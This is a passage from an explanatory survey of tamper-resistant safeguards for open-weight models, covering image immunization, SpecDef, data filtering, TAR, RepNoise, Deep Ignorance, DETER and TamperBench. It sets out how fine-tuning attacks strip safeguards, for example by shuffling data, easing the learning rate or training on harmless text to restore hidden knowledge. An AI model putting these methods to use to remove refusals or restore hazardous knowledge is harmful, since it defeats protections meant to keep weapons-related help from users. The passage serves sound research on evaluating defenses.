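This isn't always possible, because both tasks use the same released model. Suppose the model turns each picture into two features, and the developer stretches the first by a factor of 10. Curvature grows with the square of the stretch, so it increases by a factor of 100 along that feature. If the harmful task's pictures vary equally in both features, its condition number rises from 1 to 100. If a useful task's pictures have only a hundredth as much variance in the first feature as in the second, its condition number falls from 100 to 1, which is ideal. But if the useful pictures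 vary in the same way as the harmful ones, the useful task becomes just as slow.

The method was tested on image classifiers, not image generators, and against an adversary who trains only a simple classifier on top of the model's features. For car model recognition, the condition number relative to that of the original task rose by a factor of about 3.5 on one network and 35 on another. The first network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second's rose slightly.

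The two-number example also shows why a high condition number may not be enough. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, the first step cuts the loss by 99%, from 50.5 to 0.49, even though $b$ barely moves. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They argue that a developer must also make the harmful task's loss nearly flat around the released weights, and they tested this on language models.

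The adversary can also give each number its own step size. With 0.01 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, both reach zero in a single step. Li, Wang and colleagues tried a common training method that does this against the immunized classifiers. With this method, immunization reduced accuracy by 10% instead of 36% on one car-recognition task, and by 0.9% instead of 5.6% on a flower-recognition task.

Rosati and colleagues took the idea to its extreme with SpecDef, which stretches some of the model's weights enormously and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model still generates images as before, but ordinary fine-tuning makes it break down. SpecDef kept imitations of Van Gogh poor through 50 passes of LoRA training and reduced the nudity count to zero. But it blocks *all* fine-tuning, including harmless uses such as teaching the model to draw a user's dog.

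The same paper proves a limit on such methods. An adversary who understands the change can split a stretched layer into several moderate ones, for example replacing one stretch of 1,000,000 with three of 100. The model's size grows only in proportion to the number of layers that replace each original one. In a test on a small language model, undoing SpecDef took a model 4 to 10 times as large. This would deter someone with a home computer, but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues argue that the limit applies to every method that relies only on slowing training.

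### Leaving pictures out of the training data

A developer can also remove unwanted pictures from the training data, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Whiddington reported in Artnet that the new adult-content filter had removed the model's ability to create explicit images. According to Fortune (2022), founder Emad Mostaque told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic ones. A model that can draw both might produce sexual images of children.

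Users also found that asking for Greg Rutkowski's style no longer worked. Fortune reported that this came from a change in how the model processes text, and The Decoder reported that Stability AI had not singled out artists for removal from the training data. The change resembled concept erasure more than filtering, because the model may still have learned from Rutkowski's paintings even though his name no longer produced his style.

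Some users objected to the lack of nudity. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model on such content themselves, so the company did not present the filter as a barrier to anyone with the weights.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the reverse choice, removing pictures of children. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the abusive content. When the filter missed a small share of the pictures, users needed only a few more attempts to generate a child wearing glasses than with an unfiltered model. Even after perfect filtering, fine-tuning could bring the concept back. The team concludes that current filters of this kind offer "no protection to open-weight models". The filters also made the models worse at generating harmless images related to children.

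### Models released without the safeguard

A safeguard in one model protects nobody from models released without it. Let $Q_s$ be the quality of the result an adversary can get from the safeguarded model after tampering with it, and $Q_u$ the quality from the best unprotected model they can run. The adversary gets

$$\max(Q_s,\ Q_u)$$

Even a perfect safeguard can't reduce this below $Q_u$. If an old model already produces a convincing likeness of a person, the safeguard in a new one does little to protect that person.

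An adversary with a copy of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which researchers were still using in November 2026, does not need to relearn an erased style. Zheng and Yeh used this unaltered model to generate the pictures for their relearning tests. Such pictures are a reasonable substitute for real ones in an experiment, but an adversary who could generate them would already have a model that can produce the style.

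IMMA also interferes only with training. The IMMA paper includes no tests on editors such as FLUX.2, which can put a person from one photograph into new images without fine-tuning.

The developer also has to know whom to protect. IMMA needs pictures of each concept, so immunizing a model against imitations of a private person would require photographs of that person. MIMA's tests covered at most three artists at a time.

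A safeguard can matter more when the new model is much better than every unprotected one, because an adversary who wants the extra quality has to defeat the safeguard. This advantage lasts only until another developer releases an equally good model without a safeguard.

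## Do tamper-resistant language models withstand fine-tuning?

Most tamper-resistant language models don't withstand fine-tuning. When developers have suppressed dangerous knowledge in an already trained model, other researchers have usually restored it within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, sometimes using only harmless text. (A step is one update to the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.) Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data has worked much better, but the model can still use that material if someone puts it in the prompt.

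Developers of open-weight models want two kinds of safeguard to survive fine-tuning. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, while knowledge restriction tries to leave it unable to answer them. The usual test of knowledge restriction is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions ask for expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

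### TAR's inner and outer loops

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an adversary who has the weights and can fine-tune them in any way within a limited computing budget, such as 500 steps. Someone with enough compute to train a similar model from scratch would not need to break the safeguard.

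TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For knowledge restriction, this safeguard pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text toward random vectors. TAR then trains the model further with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the computer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an adversary would. In the outer loop, it measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy has regained and adjusts the *original* weights so that the next copy will regain less. The outer loop also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, so the full objective has two parts:

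$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after one simulated attack. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and represents it much as it did before TAR. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between safety and usefulness.

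Computing an exact gradient through the simulated training would be impractical, as with Anti-DreamBooth, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moved a weight from 2 to 5, TAR would find the direction that would lower the loss at 5 and move the original weight, still at 2, in that direction. IMMA also simulates the adversary's training, but only one step at a time.

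The defense depended heavily on the choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next words. The simulated attacks then failed throughout. When the loss instead rewarded high error on hazardous text, the adversary's error rose sharply in the first few steps but then fell again, so the attack still succeeded.

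The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP scores, averaged over the attacks where relevant. RMU is an older method that also pushes representations toward random vectors.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
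|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while TAR kept most scores close to the level of random guessing. But TAR lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR helped much less with refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. The TAR model's conversation quality also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

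### Representation noising

*Representation noising* (RepNoise) came out a few months before TAR. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its three training goals: the model should become worse at predicting harmful answers, keep its abilities on harmless tasks, and turn harmful text into internal activity that looks like random noise. The training applies the last goal to each layer so that none keeps useful information for an adversary to recover.

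The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), describes this as removing the information that the layers share with harmful text. It found that the defense depended heavily on the number of training examples. In its tests, a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper also reports that large training steps could break the defense.

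### Repeating the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the models released by the TAR and RepNoise teams. They began with the teams' original code and attacks and changed only small details.

The RepNoise code had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes tested, the worst run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. When they switched to a widely used training program, the attacks succeeded more consistently. Glaze had been similarly sensitive to the adversary's fine-tuning script.

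TAR's results also varied from run to run. The TAR team had reported scores near 25% for two attacks on its biology safeguard and about 45% for a third. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so the TAR team had reported them accurately but had not repeated the attacks often enough to see how well they could work.

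Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. Fine-tuning a TAR model produced very large gradients in the first few steps, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler start to training avoided most of this damage, and the attack succeeded reliably. TAR had therefore made fine-tuning unstable without removing the knowledge.

The TAR team averaged its results across attacks, which also hid a weakness. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, although a later revision claims only "hundreds of steps". Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, which broke the biology safeguard even in the TAR team's own tests. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like a success, even though an adversary needs only one attack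 that works.

Some of the knowledge was accessible even without fine-tuning. The first TAR model scored about 25% with the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its written answers, it scored above 45%. After this test, the TAR team independently released a second version that corrected a flaw in the training data and no longer had this problem.

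The second version, however, often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It had also lost much more general ability than its MMLU score suggested:

| Test | Original model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |

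The TAR team had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where a model only has to pick an answer. The other tests require it to write one, and the TAR model's writing often broke down. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. On one set, its compliance rate rose from 22% to 32%, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

### Hidden knowledge

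Fine-tuning on harmless data provides the strongest evidence that these methods hide knowledge. Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and much of its ability to answer harmful questions returned. They also trained the TAR model on the text its developers had used to preserve its ordinary abilities. The model's score on the biology questions largely recovered, although this text should not have taught it the restricted knowledge.

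Suppose a toy model stores a dangerous fact as the number 7 and a harmless fact as the number 3, and multiplies both by a switch before giving an answer. Setting the switch to 0 hides the 7 but also damages the model's answer about the 3. If someone then fine-tunes the model on the harmless fact alone, training moves the switch back toward 1, and the 7 returns even though no fine-tuning example contained it. If the model had never stored the 7, the adversary would have to teach it that fact.

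Real models don't have a single switch, but the example shows why training on harmless text can undo a safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing knowledge from models.

### Filtering the original training data in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The training data for all but one model excluded most documents related to biological threats.

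To find these documents, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple search then flagged any training document containing at least two of the terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used for the last 50 billion tokens. The weaker filter did the same for the main collection, but in the smaller one it used a text classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, and removed only 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

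The team also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They dropped the questions that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices. They also built a harder test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

On the harder test, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but filtering was a slightly less effective safeguard than *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

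O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as circuit breaking and similar methods withstood. The team ran this fine-tuning four times, twice with LoRA and twice by training all the weights.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it.

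When O'Brien and colleagues altered a filtered model's internal activity while it was answering the multiple-choice test, its score rose substantially, but this didn't happen on the harder test. They suspect that the alteration helped the model use test-taking tricks without giving it new knowledge.

They also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping that an adversary would then have to correct the falsehoods as well as supply the missing information. But these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by teaching them the subject's vocabulary.

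### Supplying the missing information

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each one with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied summaries together.

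This weakness matters most when the model can search the web or read a user's files. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right document may not need much help from a model. But that person may not understand the document, and a filtered model may still be able to explain or combine what it reads.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the missing documents. With an open-weight model, the developer can't control what users put in the prompt.

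### How expensive is 10,000 steps?

Each of these fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two data-center graphics cards, which many adversaries could afford. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be an attacker's main obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and their own attack used the finished data. An adversary who had to collect truly dangerous material might find the attack harder, but nobody has measured how much material they would need or how good it would have to be.

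The results come from modest models. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions, and didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones. The attacks tested also failed to restore the knowledge, but a better attack might succeed.

Filtering training data seems to work better for some safeguards than for others. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text, their models did not consistently become harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialist knowledge depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. Filtering pictures of children out of an image model's training data also gave little protection against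 fine-tuning, perhaps because a few pictures are enough to teach a visual concept.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Later work has tried to strengthen filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so the model loses less useful text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which training concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public model and keep a complete version for trusted users.

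Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first filtered out the most medical documents, 20% of the training text. During *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with an extra one that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

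They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took for their smallest and largest models.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
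| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of text by about 20. The advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. However, suppression also left the largest model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, than it was with document filtering alone.

The adversary still needed very little fine-tuning. The largest model had originally trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and 2.09 million is about 0.01% of that.

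*Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, measured something different, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict these figures. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Prediction depends partly on style and common vocabulary, which a model may relearn long before the facts. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so a developer can't use either result as a general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

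*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) pursues the more demanding goal of keeping a released model from learning a chosen capability, even when someone later trains the model on data that teaches that capability.

### Testing 21 models with TamperBench

Until recently, developers of these defenses chose their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best defenses last only several hundred steps in outside tests.

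In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine types of tampering to 21 open-weight language models. For each model and type of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Tampering can also ruin a model. Without this rule, the most harmful settings reduced one model's score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request but give useless answers.

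Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 45%. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

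Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defenses did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. A method called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help a company fine-tune a model on its own documents without accidentally weakening the model's refusals. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every model with a tuned defense still scored at least 0.82.

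Larger models were no safer in a more limited set of tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same type of attack. TamperBench focuses on refusals and did not test models with filtered training data, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

### Why these defenses are hard to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems now studied in research on attacks against language models are harder to define, solve and measure than earlier ones. One of their examples is models that resist fine-tuning.

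In older research on image classifiers, an attacker could change only the input, often by at most 8/255 per pixel. Defending against even these limited attacks remains a largely unsolved problem. An attacker with an open-weight model can change both the input and the weights, with no natural limit on how much. A model with 8 billion weights has about 10,000 times as many values to change as a 512-by-512-pixel color picture. The attacker also chooses the data, the step size and the length of training, and a tester can't try every combination. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the tester chose poor settings, as happened in the original tests of TAR.

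Success is also hard to measure. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a written answer would help a person cause harm. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Usefulness is hard to measure too, because people use language models for many different tasks.

Rando and colleagues address the objection that the field is finally studying realistic problems and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that average resistance may have improved but see little progress against the strongest attacks. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the science work on narrower problems with clear rules.

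*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computer may need fewer resources to get around its safeguards by manipulating the prompt or the model's internal activity than by fine-tuning it.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) specifies attacks in this way. Its method protects a small part of the model, for example by encrypting it, and lets users train the rest. The paper's claims don't cover adversaries who remove, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning.
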